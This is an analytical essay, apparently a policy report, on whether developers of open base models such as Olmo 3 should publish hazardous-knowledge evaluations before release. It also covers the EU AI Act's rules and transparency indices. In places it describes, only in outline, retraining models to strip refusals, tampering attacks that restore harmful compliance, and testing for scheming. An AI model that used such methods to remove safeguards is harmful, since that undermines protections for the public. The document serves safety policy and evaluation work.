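1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the people who might attempt it and their resources. Here it is someone with a little training in biology and not much money who wants to produce a known pathogen. A state laboratory would need a separate analysis, because it already employs experts.
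2. **Establish the existing risk.** The analyst estimates how likely the harm is without the new model. This person already has web search, textbooks and every model online, including chat models from which other users have removed the refusals.
3. **List the existing defences.** Suppliers can check orders, laboratories restrict access, and the practical work is difficult. None of this depends on which model the person consulted.
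4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Olmo 3 32B scores 60.5% on WMDP and Qwen3.5 27B scores 70.0%. The two need similar hardware, so on this evidence an attacker gains nothing from Olmo.
5. **Estimate how easily society could defend against any added risk.** If Olmo had been unusually good at, say, correcting failed experiments, the analyst would ask whether suppliers could tighten their checks in response. With no added risk in step 4, there is nothing new to defend against.
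6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** WMDP is only a proxy for practical help, and nobody has published a comparison of the two models after retraining both for harm.

The answer may be different for another threat. Kapoor and colleagues assessed two threats and judged the marginal risk low for one, automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers have had such tools for years and defenders can use the same models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for the other, sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and many of these models run on a phone or laptop.

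These judgements also go out of date. The low rating for vulnerability searches is from February 2024. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recounts Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. An open model with those abilities would need a new analysis.

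Marginal risk is a good reason not to demand a worst-case evaluation of every base model, but developers should still do some testing because the fourth step of the marginal-risk analysis requires evidence. For example, Ai2 can't cite Qwen's higher score as reassurance unless someone has measured Olmo's. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, which they considered insufficient evidence of added risk. A developer that claims its model adds no risk should meet the same standard of evidence.

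Running WMDP takes so little effort that it is hard to justify guessing a model's hazardous knowledge from general benchmarks instead. The guess would often be right, since hazardous knowledge tends to rise with general ability. But O'Brien and colleagues removed much of a model's hazardous knowledge by filtering its training data, and left its general ability intact. A developer that trains on an unusual quantity of biology papers might produce a model with more hazardous knowledge than its general benchmarks suggest.

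Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh the benefits against the risk, account for what is lost by withholding a model, or cover unforeseen dangers. Models without safety training can have considerable benefits. For example, some researchers use them to simulate how people talk to each other online, including toxic speech that a chatbot would suppress. The framework is most useful to Ai2 for deciding how much testing a release needs.

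### Who can test the model in time

Ai2 argues in *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) that safety is too large a problem for any single organisation. It therefore publishes its data, models and evaluation methods so that the whole research community can work on it. This argument has some merit, since Goodfire found the flaw in Olmo's preference data and the Apertus team measured what Olmo 3 Base knows about dangerous subjects.

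But both did so after the release. If the Apertus team had found that Ai2's model scored higher on pathogen knowledge than any other open model, Ai2 could have done nothing about the existing copies. Outsiders may also never test a model. There are no known safety results for Comma or SmolLM3, for example.

Ai2's statements also favour testing. In the 2024 post, it says safe AI starts with understanding "what the model understands". A year later, when OpenAI released gpt-oss, Hanna Hajishirzi, Ai2's senior director of AI, argued that open weights were not enough. Her statement, published by GeekWire, listed "shared evaluations" alongside open data and intermediate checkpoints. By that standard, a base model without published safety results is not fully open. Ai2 also has a Safety Committee and a Safety Review Board to review its research, and either would be well placed to ask for the results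 before a release.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different doubt, about whether developers can be trusted to test their own models. A developer that builds the strongest attack it can with its own model might find that the model is useful for hacking and that the developer can't prevent this. It would then have to release the model despite knowing this, or withhold it. They write, "It is much better for them to not find out in the first place", and recommend that third parties lead such testing.

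A developer has a conflict of interest in testing its own model and may not be the best tester. But only the developer has the weights before release, so the argument for developer evaluation should rest on the narrower premise that nobody else can arrange a test in time. Before releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The conflict of interest matters less for a standard benchmark like WMDP, because anyone can rerun it after release and a developer that reported a false score would risk exposure within days.

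A better objection is that evaluation costs small projects proportionally more, because much of the cost is the same whatever the project's size. At $2 per processor-hour, three days of evaluation on an eight-processor machine cost about $1,150, or 0.04% of the cost of Olmo 3 Think 32B. Ai2's smallest Olmicro model takes about a day to pretrain on the same kind of machine, so three days of evaluation would cost about three times as much as the training. The tests run faster on a small model, but a researcher needs just as long to read the outputs.

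A worst-case evaluation like OpenAI's, which assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars, is far beyond the budget of most academic groups. If every developer had to run one, these groups would have to stop releasing large base models. The companies that could still afford it rarely publish their training data, so researchers would lose the models they can learn most from.

Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should bear some of the social costs of misuse, just as they profit from beneficial uses. By this reasoning, Ai2 would bear less, because it is a non-profit that gives its models away. That might excuse it from paying for other people's defences, but it's a weak reason to skip a $1,150 test.

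### Whether the results would change anything

People in the field already know that a base model has had no refusal training. If an evaluation could only confirm this, developers would be right to skip it and put a warning on the model card.

A safety evaluation can show more about a model than the label "base" does. The larger base models in the Apertus team's comparison differed by up to 14 points on WMDP, which nobody could have predicted from that label. The common assumption that base models comply with harmful requests also isn't entirely accurate, since some refuse nearly half of them. Some people who download a base model are building products rather than studying language models, and they could respond to a bad toxicity score by adding a filter, using a careful prompt such as URIAL, or picking another model.

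Besides releasing or cancelling a model, a developer can publish the smaller version and hold back the larger one, or arrange a worst-case evaluation first. Thinking Machines describes a staged release in which a limited group gets access through a programming interface, then the public does, with monitoring. Along the way, the company can offer hosted fine-tuning, which lets people retrain the model without downloading it. It publishes the weights only if the evidence from earlier stages supports doing so. This process would be unfamiliar to Ai2, but outside evaluators could use a hosted version for a month or two while Ai2 finished its paper.

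A more cynical objection is that a developer that has spent millions on a model will explain away any result. That seems likely if it decides what counts as a bad result after seeing the score. The developer would be more credible if it announced a rule before testing. For instance, it could promise to delay releasing the weights if the model beat every downloadable model on WMDP by more than three points, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Without a commitment like this, there is little reason to think the results could change the release.

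Some evaluation results could help an attacker. Wallace and colleagues considered this before publishing their account of how to retrain gpt-oss for harm. They described the method only in outline, kept the retrained weights private, and judged that the benefits of transparency outweighed the remaining concern. A table of scores could also help an attacker slightly by showing that Qwen3.5 27B knows more than Olmo, but it saves little work because anyone able to use these models can run WMDP on them. The WMDP questions also carry some risk, since Wallace and colleagues included the benchmark's biology and chemistry sections in the training data for their attack.

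The risk that published results could help someone misuse a model is a reason to publish carefully, but not a reason to skip the evaluation. A developer can report its scores, an outline of its method and its rule for delaying a release, while withholding the prompts that worked, the most dangerous answers and any retrained weights. If even a score seemed too dangerous to publish, the developer should not release the weights, which would be more dangerous than the score.

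### What risk researchers and open developers ask for

Casper and colleagues say nobody can fully assess an open-weight model without testing it under "tampering", meaning any change a user might make to it, such as fine-tuning it or editing its weights. The 22 researchers come from universities, companies, non-profits and the UK AI Security Institute. Four of them also worked on the marginal-risk paper with Kapoor, so the two papers don't represent opposing camps.

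Researchers compared what developers had reported about the most downloaded model from each of ten organisations, all from families released in 2025. Six developers reported selecting training data for safety, but only the report for gpt-oss included a tampering evaluation. The researchers stress that developers may have done more than they reported, and that the comparison is not intended as a scorecard.

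Developers who rely on ordinary tests may miss harmful capabilities, because these tests can understate what a base model knows. Developers also have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in an ordinary test but disappear after a little retraining. This is hardly a concern for Olmo 3 Base, which has no refusal training to make its scores look better, but ordinary tests could still miss any harmful capabilities it has.

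Casper and colleagues confine themselves to technical problems and leave governance to others, so they are not demanding that every developer run a worst-case evaluation. Several of the problems they list would also make such a requirement hard to define. There is no standard procedure. Results vary with the training data, the learning rate and the type of attack, and trying every combination would cost too much. Nobody yet knows which attacks are essential and which are redundant. A university group required to run a worst-case evaluation now would have to design much of it from scratch, and its results would be hard to compare with anyone else's. Casper and colleagues also say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones, and they ask others to stay open to evidence in either direction.

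Thinking Machines writes that testing "must be a necessary part" of its release process. To find the worst case, the company trained versions of both Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and compared them with existing open-weight models. It found that they offered no help with weapons or hacking that the existing models didn't already offer. The company calls that kind of finding "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether existing dangers would be easier to exploit because the models are easy to customise or can handle more than text. Staged access suits the company's business, since it runs a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker, but its reasoning doesn't depend on that.

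Others have mainly resisted limits on open weights. After Anthropic announced Mythos, critics argued that the world's digital infrastructure wouldn't be ready for a similarly capable open model. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, replied in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that the critics had reduced too many unknowns to one simple policy, which could weaken cybersecurity. In July 2026, Microsoft organised an open letter defending open weights, signed by 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the letter warns that closed models can also "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

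Lambert and the letter's signatories are answering people who want to restrict open models. One can agree with everything in the letter and still think that Ai2 should run WMDP before releasing a model. Some developers may fear that governments would use published hazard scores to set limits. They could, but without scores governments tend to use cruder measures, such as the amount of computation used in training, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe the usual compute threshold as rather arbitrary. An open developer with a weak model would probably do better under a limit based on measured danger.

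### Three duties and the premises they need

A developer might be obliged to provide a warning, an evaluation of the model as released, or a worst-case evaluation. These obligations differ greatly in cost, and the arguments for them don't all depend on the same premises.

| Duty | What the developer does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| To warn | Says on the model card that the model has no refusal training, what the developer has tested, and what it leaves to users | People can use the model directly |
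| To publish an as-is evaluation | Tests the model exactly as released and publishes the scores and method | People can use it directly, the developer can arrange the tests, and the results could change its use or release |
| To run a worst-case evaluation | Has experts prompt and retrain the model for harm before the weights go online | All four premises, and evidence that the model may add to existing risk |

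No objection removes the developer's duty to warn users, because a warning takes almost no effort to write. Experts may learn nothing from it, but not every user is an expert. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that open developers disclose which safety practices they follow and which they leave to the people who build on the model. That would be fuller than Ai2's present warning. Ai2 could improve the warning for Olmo 3 Base considerably by adding that it has published no safety evaluation of the model and that anyone who deploys it should run their own.

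An as-is evaluation would be useful even if developers could recall their models, because people need the information to choose a model. Toxicity and bias scores are useful mainly because they inform users, so publishing them a week after the weights would do little harm. But developers need the WMDP score before release because it might lead them to delay, and they can't recall the weights afterward.

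Whether a worst-case evaluation is worth running depends on marginal risk, which is how much more dangerous the release would make the world. The evaluation is expensive and has no standard method, and its main purpose is to measure that risk. If a cheap test shows that the model has clearly less knowledge than others already online, a worst-case evaluation is unlikely to change the decision about releasing it.

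### Four test cases

OLMo 2 1B is a small model released mainly for researchers to study. A model this size can still have hazardous knowledge, since the 1B Llama in FAR.AI's experiments scored around 55% on WMDP. But models many times larger have been online for years, and it's hard to imagine a score that would lead an attacker to choose the small one. Evaluation results therefore couldn't plausibly change the decision to release it, and a warning is enough.

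A developer that promotes a base model for products should publish an evaluation of the model as released. For example, IFM built the smallest K2 Horizon model for smartwatches, so members of the public may read its output. Toxicity and bias scores could affect how manufacturers use it.

By October 2026, Olmo 3 32B trailed its open-weight peers, and according to Xu and colleagues, fully open models still trail open-weight ones generally. But a 32B model is good enough for people to build products on, and the tests cost a tiny fraction of the training. Its developer should publish an as-is evaluation and have the WMDP score before releasing the weights.

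If a base model is clearly less capable than the open-weight models already available, showing this should be enough evaluation before release. The comparison has to include chat models as well as base models, because Casper and colleagues report that users have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

Retraining could change which of two models scores higher. A lead of nine or ten points makes that unlikely, though nobody has tested it. If the gap were only a point or two, the developer could test its own chat version with the refusals removed.

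Suppose a university group trains a fully open 32B model that scores 78% on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and the highest score among models already available to download is 70%. Corrected for guessing, the scores are about 71% and 60%. No fully open model in the Apertus team's comparison has such a lead, but a future one could.

The marginal-risk objection no longer applies, and outside testing after the release would come too late. Cost is still a serious problem, but a small budget doesn't reduce the danger to other people. The developer should withhold the weights while it checks whether the model's lead is real, for example with harder questions about practical laboratory work. If the lead holds up, the developer needs a worst-case evaluation and will probably need a partner to run it. The Apertus team and Thinking Machines both found outside organisations willing to test their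 models.

If the group could not find one, it would have to wait. Researchers who wanted the model would lose out, but perhaps not for long. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by 6 to 12 months, so other developers may well publish something equally capable within a year. Thinking Machines also argues that a model too risky to release now can become less risky as defences improve. While it waits, the group could publish its paper and code and give selected researchers hosted access to the model.

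Ai2 released more than 500 checkpoints for each of the first OLMo base models. Running a three-day evaluation on 500 of them would cost about $575,000 in processor time alone, and almost all of the results would be redundant. The right baseline is the finished model, which goes online at the same time. A checkpoint from halfway through training usually contains less knowledge than the finished model, so it adds nothing for an attacker.

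The developer can therefore run the full as-is evaluation on the finished model and test only a sample of the other checkpoints, perhaps one from the end of each training stage and a few in between. Wallace and colleagues set a precedent for testing one checkpoint in place of another when they used a near-final version of gpt-oss rather than the one OpenAI released. WMDP is cheap enough to run on every checkpoint. If it takes five minutes per checkpoint on one processor, which is probably more than a 7B model needs, 500 checkpoints would take about 42 hours and cost $83.

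Sampling fails if the developer made the model safer late in training. Suppose the developer used an unlearning method in the last stage to remove knowledge of pathogens from the model. The finished model might then score near chance on WMDP, while every checkpoint from before that stage still contained the knowledge. An attacker would download one of those instead. The developer would have to evaluate the most capable of the earlier checkpoints as a separate release, or leave them out of the release.

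## What the law asks of open base models

The law requires much less of Ai2 than morality does. The European Union's AI Act is the law most likely to apply to Olmo 3 Base, because its rules cover models far below frontier scale. But only one of the Act's duties for models of this scale mentions evaluation results, and open-source developers are exempt from it. The Act requires developers to carry out an evaluation only for much larger models.

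### Which models the AI Act covers

The Act has rules for "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. That definition is hard for developers to apply, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications) and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission, training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about 10²³ operations.

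The Act itself sets a second threshold, 10²⁵. It presumes that a model above this threshold is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties.

For most large language models, a developer can estimate the training compute C from the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make the prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. Olmo 3 7B was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5.9 × 10¹²), or 2.5 × 10²³, operations.

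| Model | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Multiple of 10²³ | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.9 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 19 trillion | 9.1 × 10²³ | 9 | 9% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 11 | 11% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 71 | 71% |

The Apertus figures include the 15 trillion tokens used for version 1.0, because Xu and colleagues continued training the same weights. The figure for Olmo 3 32B includes both of its midtraining runs, which Ai2 merged into one model.

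Ettinger and colleagues also report the number of processors and the training time, which can be used to check the 32B estimate. Base training took about 43,000 processor-days on H100s, each with a theoretical peak of 989 trillion operations per second. If the processors ran at 50% of their peak, as the Commission assumes in its examples, the total is about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The formula's lower figure is probably closer, since the recorded days include crashes and evaluations. The Commission wants estimates accurate to within 30%, so Ai2 would have to use its measured utilisation, but neither figure is near a threshold.

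Some open base models fall below the threshold of 10²³ training operations. The smallest Olmicro model was pretrained in a day, which would come to about 7 × 10²⁰ operations even on eight H100s running at full theoretical speed. That is less than a hundredth of the threshold.

### Whether a non-profit's release counts

Ai2 might argue that the rules don't apply to it at all, because it is a non-profit and gives its models away. The rules apply to developers that place a model on the EU market, which the Act defines as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity".

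The Commission gives this argument some support. After a public consultation it raised the threshold to 10²³, partly because its earlier examples had included research models from academic groups and non-profits, and it decided these were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. But a free release can still be commercial, and the Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. The rules also apply to developers that supply the EU market wherever they are based, including Seattle or, like the Apertus team, Switzerland.

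The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Ai2 would be sensible to assume that the rules cover Olmo 3, since the duties that remain after the open-source exemption are light. A company releasing a base model for use in products would have a much weaker case that the rules don't apply to it.

### What Article 53 requires, and what openness removes

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, sets out four main duties for developers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation, including the results of the model's evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. They must have a policy for complying with copyright law. They must also publish a summary of the training content,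 using an official template.

Unless their model poses systemic risk, open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties and from Article 54, which requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The table combines these rules with the additional duties in Article 55.

| Duty | General-purpose model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
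|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities, including evaluation results | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for developers outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
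| Risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The exemption deprives the public of less safety information than it might seem to. Article 53 requires a developer to document the results of its evaluation, but doesn't specify a test for hazardous knowledge, and the authorities must keep what they receive confidential. Even a closed developer could therefore comply fully without giving its users any safety results.

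The reasoning behind the exemption is still weak on evaluation. Lawmakers assumed that an open model is transparent if its weights, architecture and information about its use are public. But the European Commission points out that an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data, so open developers must still publish a summary of it. An open release also doesn't necessarily reveal whether anyone tested the model's ability to help with weapons. The best counterargument is that outsiders can test the weights themselves, though only after release, whereas they can't reconstruct undisclosed training data from the weights.

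Oddly, the law still requires Ai2 to provide a summary of its training mix, even though Ai2 has published the whole mix. Ai2 has published no safety results for Olmo 3 Base, which the law doesn't require.

### Conditions for the exemption

To qualify, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. A licence does not qualify if it is limited to research or non-commercial use, or if it requires large companies to negotiate separate terms. Olmo 3 appears to qualify easily, since people can download it for free with no access gate.

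Apertus 1.5 is a harder case because people must accept a use policy before downloading the final models. That policy could count as a restriction, even though the licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard open-source one. The Commission allows reasonable safety measures, such as user verification, and proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. But it treats requiring personal data as equivalent to charging money, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. The Apertus team can probably defend its download conditions on those grounds, particularly if its updates fix safety flaws. Still, a developer that adds such conditions to reduce misuse takes on a legal risk it would otherwise avoid.

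Information about the model's use must also be public, and the Commission says it should cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities and limitations. A base model's lack of refusal training is surely a limitation, but the developer has to describe it without having to measure it, so the warning on Ai2's model card would probably be enough.

### Why missing alignment training changes little

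A model's legal category depends on its compute and its abilities, and alignment training changes neither much. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin when the large pretraining run starts, and it treats everything the same developer does afterwards as work on the same model. Olmo 3 Base 32B, its checkpoints, and the Instruct and Think versions built on it are therefore legally one model at different stages.

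Ai2 therefore can't avoid the rules by calling the base model unfinished. The Commission makes an exception for a model that was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP but can't competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a developer might claim this exception for a base model that follows instructions badly. The claim would be hard to defend, because a base model often gives useful answers when the prompt includes a few examples.

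Article 53 does not require separate results for each stage, so the base model gets no separate scrutiny. A developer without the exemption could presumably test only its chat model and hand over those results, even though they are weak evidence of how the base model behaves.

Companies that add their own post-training rarely become responsible for the model, because the Commission considers them the provider of a new model only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. Repeating Ai2's nine days of post-training for Olmo 3 Think 32B on all 1,024 processors would take about 21% of the processor time used to train the base model. Removing a model's refusals takes far less processor time.

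### When evaluation becomes compulsory

*Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate the risks. An open licence doesn't exempt developers from these requirements.

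Because the Commission counts all stages of a model's development as one model, the duty should extend to base weights that the developer publishes. A base model without alignment training lacks the chat model's refusals, so the developer couldn't rely on them to address the base model's risks.

Apertus 1.5 70B is the closest of the four models to this duty. It would cross 10²⁵ FLOP at about 23.8 trillion training tokens, 6.8 trillion more than it has used so far. Further training by the same team counts toward the total, so a few more updates the size of 1.5, which used about 2 trillion tokens, would cross the threshold. A larger model would cross it after far fewer tokens. A model with 375 billion parameters, the size of the biggest K2 Horizon, would need about 4.4 trillion if it used every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model of that size would need more.

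A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will exceed the compute threshold for systemic risk, which may be before training starts. It can argue at the same time that the model isn't among the most advanced, and submit actual or forecast benchmark results as evidence. But it can't use safeguards to argue that the model falls outside the systemic-risk category, because in the Commission's view a model with mitigations still poses the risk they are meant to reduce.

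The Commission can also designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This rule might not cover the hypothetical university model with an unusually high WMDP score, because the Commission would compare it with the most advanced models and not with other models that people can download.

### What changed in 2026

The duties for general-purpose models haven't changed since the guidelines appeared, but the Commission can now enforce them. The main amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, became applicable on 27 July 2026 and postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the general-purpose duties and repeats the 10²³ threshold. The official text of Article 53 from the same date has no amendments marked.

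Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a non-profit with little revenue could be fined up to €15 million. The Commission can also ask a developer to recall a model, though for open weights this would only stop new downloads from the developer's own page.

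Olmo 3 and Apertus came out after the duties took effect in August 2025, so the Commission can now enforce those duties against both. Developers of models released before then, such as OLMo 2, have until August 2027 to comply.

### California and New York

The two main American state laws set much higher thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its strictest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two figures after amendments this year. Apertus 1.5 70B would need 14 times as much compute to reach 10²⁶, and Olmo 3 32B about 90 times. Neither law therefore requires anything of these releases.

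### Where compute is a poor guide to danger

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and it is even less reliable as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Apertus 1.5 70B used about 28 times as much compute as Olmo 3 7B, yet their base models' scores on WMDP are statistically indistinguishable, at 55.9% and 54.5%. Olmo 3 32B scores 60.5% with less than a sixth of the Apertus model's compute. This is probably partly because much of Apertus's training went to other things, including images, audio and more than 1,000 languages.

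The filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues show a sharper contrast. Their filtered and unfiltered models each took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train but differed greatly in hazardous knowledge. No compute threshold could separate the two models, and this threshold excludes both.

Training compute also doesn't measure what a model learns from other models. When a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation, the Commission doesn't count the compute that went into the larger model. It also doesn't count compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data. Olmo 3's midtraining data includes reasoning traces from Gemini and QwQ, but Olmo's total includes none of the compute used to train those two models.

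The one-third rule for modifications has a similar gap. O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens in their retraining attack, only about 0.05% of the original training data. An attacker who succeeded with a hundred times as much would still be far below the threshold at which a modified model legally counts as new.

A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, which is a large advantage over WMDP, which can only be run once the model exists. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide who should run an inexpensive test, but a bad substitute for the test's result. The Act allows a better approach, since the Commission can add benchmarks to the criteria for systemic risk without new legislation.

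## How existing transparency ratings score base models

Ratings can lead a developer to disclose more than the law requires. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much companies reveal about their models. It has never covered Ai2, and half of its indicators on risks and mitigations don't apply to a base model. Ai2 scores very well on other ratings, which measure openness, but it could score equally well without testing a model for safety.

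### How the index works

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index with researchers from MIT and Princeton. "Foundation model" is a broad term for a large model that people adapt to many uses. The first edition (2023) covered 10 developers. The third, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. One indicator is whether the company has disclosed how much data it trained the model on. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 what happens once people are using it.

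The scoring has four steps:

1. Each company gets a score for one flagship model, chosen for its cost, capabilities and effect on society.
2. The company writes a report that addresses every indicator. If it declines, the researchers compile one from what the company has already published. In 2025, seven companies wrote their own reports and the researchers compiled the other six.
3. Two researchers score each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.
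4. The company sees its scores and can object or disclose more. This step raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The average score in 2025 was 41, down from 58 the year before. Changes to the indicators may explain part of the drop, because 55 were new and only nine had stayed the same. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last place with 14.

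A score also reflects how much effort a company puts into the rating process. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that didn't, partly because they could disclose information the researchers could not have found.

Ai2 could not take part in the index because Wan and colleagues exclude non-profits and universities, whose practices they say naturally differ from those of companies. They contacted 23 companies and name 22. Ai2 isn't among those named, and the rule makes it very unlikely to be the unnamed one. The rule also excludes EleutherAI and the universities behind Apertus and Marin, so the index leaves out most of the developers that publish their training data.

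No 2026 edition appears to have come out yet. The article by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is the journal version of the 2025 edition.

### The risk and mitigation indicators on a base model

If the index did cover Ai2, the flagship would probably be Olmo 3 Think 32B, and Olmo 3 Base would get no score of its own. Supposing that the researchers scored the base model anyway, these are the ten indicators on risks and mitigations:

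| Indicator | What earns the point | Olmo 3 Base |
|---|---|---|
| Risks taxonomy | Disclosing the risks considered during development | Applies |
| Risks evaluation | Testing for risks before release and publishing the results with the model | Applies |
| Reproducibility of risks evaluation | Publishing the code and prompts | Applies |
| Pre-deployment risk evaluation | Naming outsiders who evaluated the model before deployment | Applies, if publishing the weights counts as deployment |
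| External risk evaluation | Naming the parties contracted to evaluate risks | Applies |
| Mitigations taxonomy | Disclosing the post-training mitigations | No post-training |
| Mitigations mapped to risks | Explaining which mitigation addresses which risk | Nothing to map |
| Mitigations efficacy | Testing the effect of the post-training mitigations and publishing it | Nothing to test |
| Reproducibility of mitigations evaluation | Publishing the code and prompts | Nothing to repeat |
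| Theft prevention | Disclosing the security measures that stop people copying or leaking the weights | Anyone may copy them |

All five risk indicators suit a base model. Ai2 has published no safety results for Olmo 3 Base, so it would rightly lose the point for risks evaluation. The Apertus team's scores wouldn't count because they came out after the release and Wan and colleagues accept only the developer's own communications as evidence.

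None of the mitigation indicators suits a base model, partly because of their wording. In earlier editions, developers had to describe and demonstrate their mitigations. Wan and colleagues replaced this with a list of "post-training mitigations", which leaves out anything a developer does during pretraining. A developer that filtered dangerous biology out of its pretraining data and showed that the filter worked, as O'Brien and colleagues did, would get no credit for it under these indicators.

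It would get some credit elsewhere, because three indicators cover data processing. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM earned all three points. It described a pipeline with a filter for malware and for hateful, abusive and profane text, and gave the filter's purpose as removing "potentially toxic or harmful content". The points are for describing the filter, so a company gets them even if the filter has little effect. OpenAI's biology filtering for gpt-oss, for example, seems to have had little effect.

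Theft prevention is the oddest of the ten, because companies that publish their weights can still earn the point. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that lets anyone download its flagship model, Jamba 1.6, earned three of the five mitigation points. Two were for listing its mitigations and mapping them to risks. The third must have been for theft prevention, because only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point for efficacy, and no company earned the one for reproducibility. By the same reasoning, IBM also earned the theft prevention point for Granite 3.3, which is downloadable too. The two companies may have described how they secure models before release, but that security has no bearing on the safety of weights that are already public.

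One of the capability indicators has the same fault as the mitigation indicators. Until 2024, a company earned a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues thought this too easy, since a phrase like "text generation" could satisfy it. They now require a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically optimised during post-training. That tells people more about a chatbot, but it means Ai2 can't earn the point for a base model, even though it has said which abilities it tried to improve in the later stages of base training.

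### When "not applicable" earns a point

A base model wouldn't necessarily lose all the points that don't apply to it, because a company can sometimes earn points on the index by stating that it has nothing to disclose. IBM earned five data-related points this way. It got one for saying that it had collected no new data from human workers, two for writing "not applicable" under those workers' instructions and pay, and two for stating that it doesn't train on its customers' prompts.

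Other allowances cover information that a company can't give. IBM earned a point for explaining that a contract forbade it to discuss what it paid one of its data suppliers. A developer that rents its processors can earn a point on energy use by saying that it doesn't have the figure and naming the provider that does.

These allowances are sensible. Readers learn something about the model when they read that IBM hired no data workers, and questions about pay no longer apply. A statement that Olmo 3 Base has no post-training mitigations would be informative in the same way. However, each allowance applies to a particular indicator, so mitigations may not be treated the same way.

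By definition, the risks evaluation criterion requires the developer to have evaluated the model, so disclosing that no safety evaluation was run should earn no credit. Unlike labour conditions, which don't exist if a model had no data workers, any dangerous knowledge a model picked up in training is still there if nobody tests it.

### BLOOMZ in 2023

The question of how to treat inapplicable indicators goes back to the first edition, which scored ten models, including BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned version of BigScience's base model BLOOM. No model scored above 54 that year, but Lambert and three co-authors argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023) that BLOOMZ deserved 87%.

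All four had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that did, which is a reason for caution about the 87%. Some of the gap comes from facts they say the researchers missed. For example, BLOOMZ lost a point for not reporting who owned the computers that trained it, although the paper on the model names the owner. Another part comes from disputes over licences. They say BLOOMZ lost at least seven points because the index gave credit for corporate terms of service but not for the open licence that already set out what users may do.

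Their more important complaint is that over 10 of the indicators couldn't apply to BLOOMZ, or to any research model with a permissive licence. One was the share of applications in each sector of the economy. The developer of a downloadable model can't know this without monitoring its users, which would be much worse than leaving the question blank. About as many indicators assumed that the developer stores its users' data, and BLOOMZ lost points on seven of those.

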